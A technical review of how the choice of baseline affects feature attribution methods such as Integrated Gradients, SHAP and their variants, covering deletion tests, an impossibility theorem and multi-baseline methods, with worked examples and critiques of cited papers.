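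An earlier paper, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), had already preferred deletion to insertion because insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the input. It also found that insertion favours maps that spread credit widely. Preferring deletion favoured the paper's own method, which did best on that metric, while RISE, a competitor, did best on insertion.

### Which method wins on a linear model

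Picard and colleagues also show that the problem occurs even in a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so replacing features in decreasing order of wᵢxᵢ gives the lowest possible deletion score.

Four attribution methods produce that order. Input×gradient gives each feature the score wᵢxᵢ, and IG with a zero baseline gives the same score because the slope of a linear model is constant along the path. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the fall in output, which is also wᵢxᵢ. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the scores, feeds the model many randomly masked copies of the input and averages the outputs for the copies in which the feature was visible. On a linear model, this average equals a constant plus half of wᵢxᵢ, so the order is unchanged. All four methods use zero to represent absence, explicitly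 or implicitly, and so does the test.

In the second proposition, the replacement adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. Picard and colleagues state that ranking features by wᵢ alone then gives the best deletion score. The plain gradient (also called saliency) produces this ranking, as does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Their proof supports the opposite order. The noise has a mean of ½, so "removing" feature i raises the expected output by ½wᵢ. The deletion score is lowest when the smallest increases come first, so the feature with the smallest weight should be removed first. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ and input (1, 1), the output starts at 3. The plain gradient removes x₁ first, and the expected output rises to 4 and then 4.5, an average of 4.25. Removing x₂ first gives 3.5 and then 4.5, an average of 4. The plain gradient therefore gets the worst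 possible score here. It would get the best score if the noise had a negative mean, and every ranking would tie if the mean were zero, because the expected output would never change.

The proposition also describes adding noise to the pixels, whereas the experiments replaced the pixels with uniform noise. On a linear model, replacing a feature with that noise lowers the expected output by wᵢ(xᵢ − ½). The best ranking is then the one IG gives with a baseline of ½ for every feature, and neither the plain gradient nor input×gradient generally produces it.

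The sign error therefore undermines the claim about plain gradients, but not the broader conclusion that the replacement determines which method scores best. For a linear model and any fixed replacement r, ranking features by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) gives the best deletion score, and IG and Shapley values produce this ranking when r is their baseline. Using the same baseline as the test therefore guarantees these methods the best possible score.

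### Combining the two scores

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had already proposed a remedy in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet photographs, removing patches rather than single pixels. They used 40 test set-ups, combining five replacements for the removed patches, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50.

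The same methods got 17 different rankings when the most important patches were deleted first, and 23 when the least important were deleted first. In one example, IG ranked ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient when patches from random training images replaced the deleted ones, but last of the three when a diffusion model (an image generator) filled the gaps.

To remedy this, they take the score for deleting the least important patches first and subtract the score for deleting the most important first. They call the result the symmetric relevance gain. When both tests use the same replacement, it amounts to insertion minus deletion.

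To see why this might help, let R be the average output, as a probability, when patches disappear in random order. A perfect ranking could lower the deletion score from R to 0 and raise the other score from R to 1. If a replacement destroys the prediction quickly, R might be 0.1. The deletion score could then improve by at most 0.1, which leaves little room to separate good rankings from random ones, while the other score could improve by 0.9. The two possible improvements, R and 1 − R, always add up to 1, so the combined score has the same range for every replacement.

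The combined score reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Its values also varied less across the 40 set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the score was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 with each improvement alone.

In response, Picard and colleagues computed the combined score for 12 methods and ten replacements on a ResNet50, and found it as unstable as the scores it combines. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw stability because their replacements didn't remove enough information. That may be only part of the reason, since one of those replacements, patches from random training images, steeply reduced the network's confidence. Picard and colleagues also ranked twice as many methods, which creates more chances for methods with similar scores to swap places. The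 combined score equalises the room for improvement, but its formula doesn't ensure that different replacements identify the same features as important. In the toy example, it still puts income first with (0, 0) and tenure first with (1.5, 0).

A newer test found more stability, but among fewer methods. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) compared insertion-minus-deletion scores on the ConvNeXt network, using three replacements. Their own method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce rankings that score well.

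| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| IG | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods' order stayed the same, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with zero replacement to 0.063 with blur. This suggests that large differences between methods can persist when the replacement changes, but it is little evidence about small differences. Ra-NEM had also been trained on all three replacements.

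### Removing information without creating strange images

A good replacement would remove the information in a region while leaving an image the network can handle normally. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and how unusual the resulting image was by its distance from the nearest training image. The existing replacements that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data, so none did well on both measures.

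They also gave the network images made up entirely of a replacement. If these contained no information, the network should not have favoured any class, but for most replacements it confidently predicted particular classes. A grey square or a field of noise may therefore affect the network's prediction even if it looks empty to a person.

One possible solution is to fill the gaps with realistic content from an image generator, but Picard and colleagues object that this content can restore what the test is meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The deletion test removes the snow first, and the generator puts it back based on the rest of the photograph. In another of their examples, a random mask and a more structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, so two very different explanations would get similar scores.

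Blücher and colleagues had judged generators more favourably. Diffusion models kept the network's confidence in the original class higher than any other replacement did, which they interpreted as a sign that the network was still responding reliably. On a vision transformer, which can process an image with patches left out, the effect closely resembled that of omitting the missing patches. The disagreement is partly about what high confidence means. Confidence alone can't show whether the network works well on a partial image or the information meant to be removed is still there.

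The same replacement can also affect two networks differently. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50s with identical architectures. One had been trained on heavily altered images and still recognised objects when large areas were replaced with a plain average colour, while the other's confidence fell much faster. Training a model on masked inputs goes further and can reduce the distribution shift directly.

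Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should depend on the model but not on the picture. They build one with feature visualisation, a technique that searches for an image that produces a chosen response inside a network. Here the target is an image for which every activation in the penultimate layer is zero. If f_ℓ is the network up to that layer, the search solves

φ* = argmin ‖f_ℓ(𝓕⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

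An image can be described by the strength r and position φ of its frequency components, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns this description back into pixels. The search fixes r at the dataset average, which keeps the image somewhat natural, and adjusts only φ. When it succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros, so the output comes entirely from that layer's biases. The images for nine networks looked very different, so an image that is "empty" for one network may not be empty for another.

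In their chart of removal against strangeness, this replacement achieves a better balance than the others. The result is promising but limited:

- The measure of strangeness uses the network's internal activations, which the search controls directly. An all-zero vector is as close to the training data as the training image with the weakest activations, so some of the advantage is built in.
- The search optimises a complete image, whereas almost every step of a deletion test mixes pieces of it with a photograph. Zero activations for the whole don't guarantee that a piece is neutral.
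- The search may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- They don't rank the attribution methods again with the new replacement, so its effect on the instability that motivated it remains unknown.

This design replaces the user's choice of a colour or a type of noise with the choice of a layer, a target response and a way to keep the image natural.

### Reading claims that a design is better

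The replacement matters most when two explanations differ only in their baseline, which is how new baseline designs are usually compared. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several fill-ins and scored each version with several replacements. When the test filled gaps with a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, Shapley values that used the same algorithm scored 0.47 and those that used the average colour scored 0.40. When the test used the average colour, the average-colour version led by 0.04. The matching version came first in three of the four tests and was 0.0015 behind the leader in the fourth.

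Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even the badly matched Shapley values beat layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.35. Although the choice of replacement didn't change which of those two kinds of method scored higher, it did change which fill-in looked best. A new baseline can therefore look like an improvement only because it resembles the replacement used in the test. The same caution applies to the deletion gains of Weighted IG, which combines several baselines.

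Some methods openly optimise for the test. Ra-NEM learns from the same kinds of replacement that are later used to score it, and *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues) adapts the baseline to whichever quality measure the user selects. This is legitimate if the user wants a good score on that measure, but the score is then weak evidence that the explanation is right in any wider sense.

Statistical significance doesn't address the problem either. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) reports that its method, BiCAM, significantly outperforms its competitors on a combined score, with 0.382 on ImageNet against 0.369 for the runner-up. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the lead, but the test masked patches only with zeros, so it doesn't show that BiCAM would still lead with a different replacement. On deletion alone, where lower is better, the runner-up scored slightly better,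 at 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation wins.

Researchers have begun to use more careful tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. *H-Sets* (2026) uses a test called ROAD, which fills gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding image to limit distribution shift. Averaging prevents a single replacement from deciding the result, but it can hide the fact that different replacements favour different rankings. In the toy example, both rankings average a deletion score of 0.75 over the two replacements, although each clearly wins with one of them. Reporting results separately for each replacement would reveal this.

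Møller and colleagues call Ra-NEM the most robust method in their comparison, but they tested robustness to small changes in the input, not to changes of baseline. For a design that sets its own baseline, a more relevant test would score it with replacements it did not use, including some far from its own baseline, and check whether it still beats simpler choices.

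## What no attribution method can guarantee

Quality scores can't show which baseline is right, because they depend on a baseline too. A method that ranked the features in the same order for every reasonable baseline would avoid the problem. Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no method can both guarantee this, even for a limited set of baselines, and keep three of the standard properties from the first section.

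### The theorem

The three properties are specificity, additivity and completeness, and IG and fixed-baseline Shapley values have all of them. Jia and colleagues add baseline invariance. For a model F and any two baselines x′ and x″ with F(x′) = F(x″), a method A is baseline-invariant if, for every input x and every pair of features i and j,

Aᵢ(x; F, x′) < Aⱼ(x; F, x′) exactly when Aᵢ(x; F, x″) < Aⱼ(x; F, x″)

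Because the two baselines have the same output, a complete method divides the same total in both cases. The motivation is that black, white, grey and average images seem equally sensible baselines for an image classifier, so the explanation shouldn't depend on which one is used.

According to the theorem, no method has all four properties, and a single counterexample proves it. The counterexample uses the model F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ and the input (1, 0), where the output is 1. Jia and colleagues use the baselines in the first and last rows of this table, and the middle rows give baselines along the path between them.

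| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | x₁ |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₁ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | x₂ |

Every row sums to 1, but the order reverses between the first row and the last. Ranking by absolute value doesn't prevent the reversal, since 2 is larger than 1 in the first row and 0 is smaller than 1 in the last.

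The model is linear and has only two weights, so the reversal doesn't depend on the complexity of neural networks, and using a simple, transparent model doesn't prevent it. Any linear model that uses at least two features has the same problem if the baseline can lie anywhere. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions for baselines with the same output, but the choice among those baselines can split that sum between two features in any proportion.

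### Closing a gap in the proof

The proof has to show that every method with the first three properties produces these scores, not only IG. Jia and colleagues do this with path methods, which add up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. IG is the path method that uses a straight line. They cite a theorem from Friedman's 2004 paper, *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing*, which implies that any method with specificity, additivity and completeness is a mixture (a weighted average) of path methods. The slopes of x₁ − x₂ are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path from (−1, −1) to (1, 0), and therefore every mixture of paths, gives x₁ a score of 1 × 2 = 2 and x₂ a score of −1 × 1 = −1.

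However, Friedman's theorem doesn't cover this model. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) had already identified this problem in earlier papers that borrowed the theorem. Friedman studied how to divide a cost among people whose demands cause it, so he assumed that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. The model x₁ − x₂ breaks the first assumption because it falls as x₂ rises, and the proof breaks the second because one of its scores is −1. Without Friedman's assumptions, a method can follow a path that doubles back on itself, and such a method has all three properties but isn't a mixture of the one-directional paths the theorem describes.

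Lundstrom and colleagues restore the result by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores whenever moving features from the baseline towards their input values never lowers the output. If the proof needed this axiom, the theorem would rule out fewer methods than originally stated.

The argument doesn't need the axiom, because a result from the first section gives the same scores without using paths. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that completeness and specificity fix the score when a model depends on only one feature. The counterexample is the sum of two such models, x₁ and −x₂. With the baseline (−1, −1), the first changes by 1 − (−1) = 2 and the second by 0 − 1 = −1. With the baseline (1, 1), they change by 0 and 1. By additivity, these changes are the scores in the table.

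Another, smaller mismatch is that Jia and colleagues define attribution only for models with outputs between 0 and 1, and x₁ − x₂ can leave that range. The model ½ + ½s(x₁) − ½s(x₂), where s is the S-shaped logistic function, stays within it. The same argument gives this model scores of about (0.23, −0.12) with the first baseline and (0, 0.12) with the second, so the theorem still holds.

Nearly linear models behave similarly. For smooth models with inputs scaled between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any method with the three properties (strictly, with linearity in place of additivity) gives each feature roughly its slope times its distance from the baseline. The error in this approximation is at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M measures how sharply the model curves, and L measures how much small changes in the model can change the attributions. When M is small,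 changing the method can't remove much of the dependence on the baseline.

### What each way out costs

Choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, as Sarpong and Commey put it. Any three of these four properties are compatible. The last two methods in this table are artificial, but they show that the theorem needs all four.

| Property given up | A method with the other three | Scores with (−1, −1) | Scores with (1, 1) |
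|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline invariance | IG | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Completeness | Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Specificity | Equal shares for all features | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Additivity | Equal shares for all features the model uses | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Equal shares are useless as explanations, so completeness is the more realistic requirement to drop. The gradient doesn't use a baseline, so its scores don't change with one. But here they sum to 0, while completeness requires them to sum to 1, the difference in output between the input and either baseline.

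Taimeskhanov and Garreau give up completeness too. They keep only linearity and build attributions from simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In their introductory version, a feature's score is the model's output averaged evenly over all values of the other features. This needs no baseline input, but the even average is itself a reference. The scores also lack specificity, since the unused feature x₂ scores 0.5 for the model F = x₁ on inputs between 0 and 1.

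Another option is to fix one baseline permanently, as some networks do by building a zero baseline into their structure. The theorem compares two baselines, so a method that allows only one can't violate baseline invariance. This guarantees consistency, but the fixed baseline may still be a poor one. One developer could fix (−1, −1) and another (1, 1), and their tools would always give opposite rankings for the same model.

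### How far a baseline can safely move

A less drastic restriction is to allow only baselines that are close together. For a linear model, a simple bound shows how close they have to be. The bound is derived here rather than taken from published work.

In a linear model with weights wᵢ, feature i scores aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) with baseline b. Suppose each coordinate of the baseline moves by some amount δᵢ, which is at most ε in either direction. The score aᵢ then changes by −wᵢδᵢ, and the gap between features i and j changes by

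|(−wᵢδᵢ) − (−wⱼδⱼ)| ≤ |wᵢ||δᵢ| + |wⱼ||δⱼ| ≤ (|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|)ε

The two features therefore keep their order if the gap between their scores exceeds (|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|)ε. In the counterexample, the baseline (−1, −1) gives a gap of 3 and both weights have size 1, so the ranking holds for any ε below 1.5. The bound can't be improved, because moving both coordinates by 1.5 leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the features tie.

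The gap between two features' SHAP scores gives a rough check on whether their ranking depends on the background sample. In a random sample of 100 records, a feature's average usually lies within 0.2 standard deviations of its true average. If two standardised features have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and their scores differ by more than (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.16, their ranking would probably be the same with the whole population as the background.

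The bound also works for additive models if we replace each weight with the steepest slope of that feature's part of the output. It doesn't carry over directly to models with interactions, because the effect of moving one feature's baseline then depends on the other features. It also doesn't help us choose between an all-black and an all-white baseline image, because switching between them moves every pixel across its whole range.

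### When the ranking should change

Many researchers don't think an explanation should be independent of its baseline. They see an attribution as the answer to a contrastive question, "why this output rather than that one?", where the baseline determines "that one".

The toy credit score, min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, supports this view. The applicant has an income of x₁ = 2 and a job tenure of x₂ = 1, and scores 1.5. Suppose the baselines are two colleagues who both score 1. The first has an income of 1.5 and no tenure, and the second has an income of 0.5 and the same tenure as the applicant. The applicant's lead of 0.5 over the first colleague comes entirely from tenure, and the same lead over the second comes entirely from income. Switching baselines therefore reverses the ranking of the features, which violates baseline invariance. Yet both explanations are correct, and a method that gave the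 same ranking for both baselines would be wrong about one of them.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately rather than treat them as an implementation detail. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, also read IG as a contrast between two predictions, and call the usual zero baseline arbitrary because it doesn't depend on the model or the input.

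*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses a fourth baseline in the climate experiment from the second section, the average map for 2070–2100. The question is then which regions made 2022 cooler than the end of the century. The Himalayas are important with this baseline and with the 1850–1880 one, but not with a map of zeros. Mamalakis and colleagues see this as an opportunity to study different scientific questions with one network. They also warn against comparing two attribution methods that use different baselines, because a difference between the questions could look like a disagreement between the methods.

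An explicit reference can still be a poor one. Higgs and colleagues agree that it helps to state the question this way, but point out that a weather model has no obvious "null" state. The seasonal average, a reference forecast and another run of the same forecast are all candidates. An average can also be a state that never occurs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues make a related point about Shapley values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Shapley values usually compare an output with the average output, but there may be no case that has the average output. If a model outputs 1 for half of all applicants and 0 for the rest, each applicant is compared with an output of 0.5, which none of them gets.

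The contrastive view is convincing when the user has a comparison in mind, but it is less helpful when the baseline only represents missing information. Someone who asks why a network recognised a killer whale probably doesn't care whether the alternative is a black image or a white one, so a feature ranking that changes between the two is defective. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only one baseline, since its classes already supply the alternatives, but that baseline must carry no signal, so the user still has to find a neutral image.

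### The case for an explicit zero baseline

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, agree that every explanation needs a stated baseline. To explain an input on its own, they recommend a default baseline of all zeros, which for a picture means a black image. Users who want a particular comparison may choose any input as the baseline. Their reason for the default is that, in their view, people and models both understand pictures through pixel values, which implicitly start from zero.

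They choose the baseline input first, accept whatever output it produces, and explain the difference between that output and the output for the actual input. They reject the usual advice to look for a baseline with an output near zero, which can work for image classifiers, because they studied DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. DETR outputs boxes and class scores even for a black image, and finding an input that would produce a chosen output is extremely hard.

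This makes hidden baselines easier to detect. ODAM, a gradient-based method for object detectors, implicitly uses zeros in one of the network's internal layers as its baseline, and Cui and Fan point out that there may be no identifiable image that produces those zeros. Their own version of IG runs the black image through the network and uses the resulting internal values as the baseline.

Cui and Fan judge explanations by attribution error, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output they are meant to explain. On 1,194 photographs, the error for DETR's class probabilities was 0.98 with ODAM and 0.03 with their method on features from the network's encoder. The calculation took about 36 minutes instead of 3. Cui and Fan concede that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because the two methods use different baselines.

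Attribution error shows whether a calculation achieves completeness, not whether the baseline is suitable. In the counterexample, (2, −1) and (0, 1) both have zero error. The argument for a zero baseline is also weaker outside images, since shifting the units of a table changes what zero means without changing any prediction. Cui and Fan's proposal usefully makes the choice of baseline visible and consistent, but it doesn't make the explanation robust to a bad choice.

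### What the scores can't reveal even with a fixed baseline

Fixing the baseline avoids the theorem of Jia and colleagues but not an earlier one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that using scores from complete and linear methods, including IG and SHAP, to infer how a model behaves near the input can be no better than random guessing. For example, a loan applicant may be unable to learn from the scores whether a higher income would help.

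For example, suppose a model has one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). If f(x) = x, the score is 1 and the output is rising at the input. If instead f(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75 and 3 − 2x after that, the score is still 1, but the output is falling at the input. The score can't distinguish the two models because it measures only the net change in output from the baseline to the input.

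The theorem extends this to any two patterns of behaviour around the input. Whatever rule a user applies to the scores, its guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms. The result requires baselines that extend outside the region of interest and a type of model that can vary freely there, such as a neural network. Linear models have the same slopes everywhere, so this theorem does not apply to them, although the one about baseline invariance still does.

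Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small neural networks on five tables and three image collections. In almost every test, IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, which represented the average record in the tables. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

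These results show that users shouldn't read IG's answers to contrastive questions as advice about small changes, but they don't make those answers wrong. Users can answer questions about sufficiently small changes with the gradient, which needs no baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that, if the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 percent of cases in which the model is sensitive to a 5 percent change in any of ten features, with no false alarms.

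A fixed baseline doesn't stop a ranking from changing when the model is retrained either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same across retrained models and put every feature in order. Two equally good models may rely on different features from a correlated pair, so an accurate ranking for one is wrong for the other. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

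### Sound explanation

In response to their theorem, Jia and colleagues abandon scores and propose "sound explanations", which show people a set of values that completely determines the model's output. Formally, they draw the system as a network of calculations and cut it in two, with the inputs on one side and the output on the other. The explanation consists of the values that cross the cut. In one example, a first model turns a patient's records into a few concepts, such as abdominal pain and abnormal blood tests, and a second model calculates the risk of cancer from those concepts. The concepts are a sound explanation because the second model receives no other input.

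This needs no baseline, since it doesn't measure contributions, but it requires developers to build the system so that a short, understandable list exists. Jia and colleagues tried this with health records from millions of patients by removing as many inputs as possible before training the final networks. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the cancer than to one who doesn't.

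| Cancer | Features before | Features after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 5,427 | 83 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Liver | 5,610 | 86 | 0.926 | 0.922 |

Accuracy hardly fell, and the remaining features included known risk factors such as smoking, diabetes and cirrhosis. Jia and colleagues report that this gave clinicians more confidence in the models.

A sound explanation shows a doctor what information a model could have used, but not which of the 83 features raised a particular patient's risk. The final model is still a neural network that can combine them in complicated ways. The concepts may also be wrong, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, because another model may have inferred a concept such as abdominal pain incorrectly. A complete list of the inputs is always sound, because it determines the output. An explanation's value therefore depends on how short and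 meaningful its list is, which the formal definition of soundness doesn't measure.

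## Averaging and weighting several baselines

If no single baseline is reliable, we can explain the prediction with several baselines and combine the results. This removes the need to find one good baseline, but it requires choosing which baselines to include and how much weight to give each. Several extensions of IG make these choices automatically.

### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced the best known of these methods. Expected Gradients averages IG over baselines drawn at random from the training data:

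EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The software picks a random training record x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, which sets a point on the straight line from x′ to the input. It multiplies the difference in feature i between the input and x′ by the slope at that point, then repeats this many times and averages the results. Each repetition needs one gradient calculation, so 200 repetitions can cover 200 baselines with about as much computation as running IG once with 200 points. Erion and colleagues needed this efficiency because they also use the attributions while training models.

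The averaged scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines. The equivalent for Shapley values is the marginal average, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley.

Averaging is usually justified because it makes a single baseline less likely to dominate the attribution. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) also give this argument in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. In the toy credit score, averaging protects the ranking from a few unsuitable records, but a majority of them would reverse it, because the ranking depends on whether most of the baselines are at (0, 0) or at (1.5, 0).

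For a linear model, averaging attributions over several baselines gives the same result as using the average record as a single baseline. The same is true of SHAP's background data. Other additive models generally have an equivalent single baseline too, but it may not be the average record. If the baselines in the toy example are evenly split, their average is (0.75, 0), which would give income a score of 0.25, whereas Expected Gradients gives it 0.5, as would a single baseline of (0.5, 0).

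When features interact, averaging over baselines can produce scores that no single baseline gives. For the model F = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), the baseline (1, −1) gives scores of (0, 2) and the baseline (−1, 1) gives (2, 0), so the average is (1, 1). A single baseline could give (1, 1) only if its two values were equal and their product were −1, which is impossible for real numbers.

Averaging replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a distribution of baselines, just as SHAP requires a choice of background data. Two lenders with the same scoring formula would explain the same score differently if one drew its baselines from all applicants and the other only from successful ones.

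Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks, which keep or remove the top-ranked features and track the model's behaviour. Expected Gradients scored better on 17, and a binomial test gave a p-value of about 0.00007. This p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats the benchmarks as independent, but all 18 used the same synthetic data. Most of the margins were also small, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The benchmarks filled in missing features with averages, resampled values or estimates based on the data, which probably favours a method whose baselines come from the data.

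### Building baselines from the input

Other methods construct their baselines from the input they are explaining. In Path-Sampled IG, which Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, the user supplies a starting baseline x′, and the extra baselines are random points on the line between x′ and the input. If one of these points lies a fraction s of the way along, running IG from it covers only the rest of the line, from s to 1. The slope at a point α therefore counts only for the baselines that come before α. If G(α) is the share of baselines that do, the average score is

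PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Kamalov and colleagues prove this equivalence, which makes the sampling unnecessary. The software can run IG once and multiply each slope by G(α), without computing any extra slopes. If the baselines are spread evenly, G(α) = α, so slopes near the starting baseline get weights near 0 and slopes near the input get weights near 1.

Kamalov and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce noise. They model the slopes as a smooth signal plus random noise, and prove that evenly spread baselines cut the variance of the scores to a third. Simulations with artificial noise on three small formulas are consistent with this result. For the linear formula, the variance fell from 0.00992 to 0.00333.

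However, the weighting also shrinks the scores. A linear model has a constant slope and G(α) averages ½, so every score is half of IG's. Halving the scores would by itself cut the variance to a quarter. The noise is therefore about 15 percent larger relative to the scores than it is in IG. The method could still help if a network's most informative slopes lie close to the input, but the simulations don't include a trained network.

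Giving more weight to slopes near the input can also understate features whose effect has levelled off. In the toy example with a starting baseline of (0, 0), income affects the output only along the first half of the line, where the weights are low. Its score is 2 × ∫₀^½ α dα = 0.25. Tenure also scores 0.5 × ½ = 0.25, so the two features tie, whereas IG scores income clearly higher.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, mix parts of the input with a default input instead. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, treats patches of a picture as the players in a Shapley value:

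1. Choose a number k, and then choose k patches at random.
2. Build a baseline that shows the original picture in those patches and a default value everywhere else.
3. Run IG from this baseline to the original picture.
4. Repeat with other patches and average the maps.

Shapley Integrated Gradients aims to approximate Shapley values, which also compare many partly revealed inputs, with much less computation, but it only partly succeeds. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and default (0, 0), IG's scores are (1, 0) and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). Shapley Integrated Gradients uses the baseline (0, 0) half of the time and the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 3) a quarter of the time each. These baselines give scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively, so the weighted average is (0.75, 0.25).

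The algorithm as printed also seems to sample baselines in the wrong proportions. Shapley values give every group size the same total weight, and Liu and colleagues' proof uses that rule. Their algorithm instead picks each size in proportion to the weight of a single group of that size, which is highest for very small and very large groups. With 12 players, about 89 percent of the baselines would contain either none of the input's players or all but one, compared with 17 percent under the rule in the proof.

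Liu and colleagues first tested the method in a small simulated maze with 12 or 20 players, where they could calculate exact Shapley values. Its rankings were closer to the exact ones than IG's were with a random, zero or mean baseline. On 500 ImageNet photographs, though, removing the pixels it ranked highest had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest with the zero and mean baselines. They still conclude that the explanations are better, largely because the maps look more focused on the object. That is weak evidence, since a map can match a person's expectations without reflecting the model.

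Neither Path-Sampled IG nor Shapley Integrated Gradients protects against a poor starting baseline. Both build new baselines by combining the input with the starting baseline, so a pixel that is the same in both is also the same in every new baseline and scores zero. If the starting baseline is a black image, the pixels of a black cat still score zero, however many baselines the method draws.

### Weighting baselines by a deletion test

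A plain average counts a poor baseline as much as a good one. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, propose to give better baselines more weight. Their method, which a 2026 revision calls Weighted IG, takes four steps for each picture:

1. Run IG with each of six baselines to get six maps.
2. For each map, mask the highest-ranked pixels first, and count how many it takes before the network's output falls to a fraction α of its original value. This count, Dα, is the baseline's fitness, and a low count is good. The standard setting is α = 0.5.
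3. Give each baseline a weight proportional to 1/Dα, scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
4. Add up the six maps using these weights.

Suppose there are two baselines, and halving the output requires masking 100 pixels with the first map and 400 with the second. The weights are proportional to the inverses of these counts, 1/100 = 0.01 and 1/400 = 0.0025, so they are 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8 and 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. A pixel that scores 0.3 on the first map and 0.1 on the second gets 0.26, whereas a plain average gives it 0.2.

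The formal definition of Dα doesn't quite match this procedure. It uses the size of the smallest set of pixels, out of all possible sets, whose removal lowers the output enough. That size is the same for every baseline, so the weights would all be equal. The algorithm's counts differ between baselines only because it masks pixels in the order each map ranks them.

Masking one pixel at a time could take 50,000 runs of the network for a picture with 50,000 pixels. Tran and colleagues use a binary search, which halves the range of possible answers at each step and needs about 16 runs. If masking 1,000 pixels brings the output below the target, the answer is at most 1,000, so the next run masks fewer.

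The printed algorithm appears to have this step backwards, because it masks more pixels when the output is already below the target. If followed literally, the search would usually end with all or none of the pixels masked. This is probably a misprint, because such a search would often give all six baselines the same count, and therefore equal weights, but the reported results clearly differ from those of a plain average.

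Even the correct search relies on the output falling steadily as pixels disappear. If the output briefly rises along the way, the search can miss the first point where the output reached the target.

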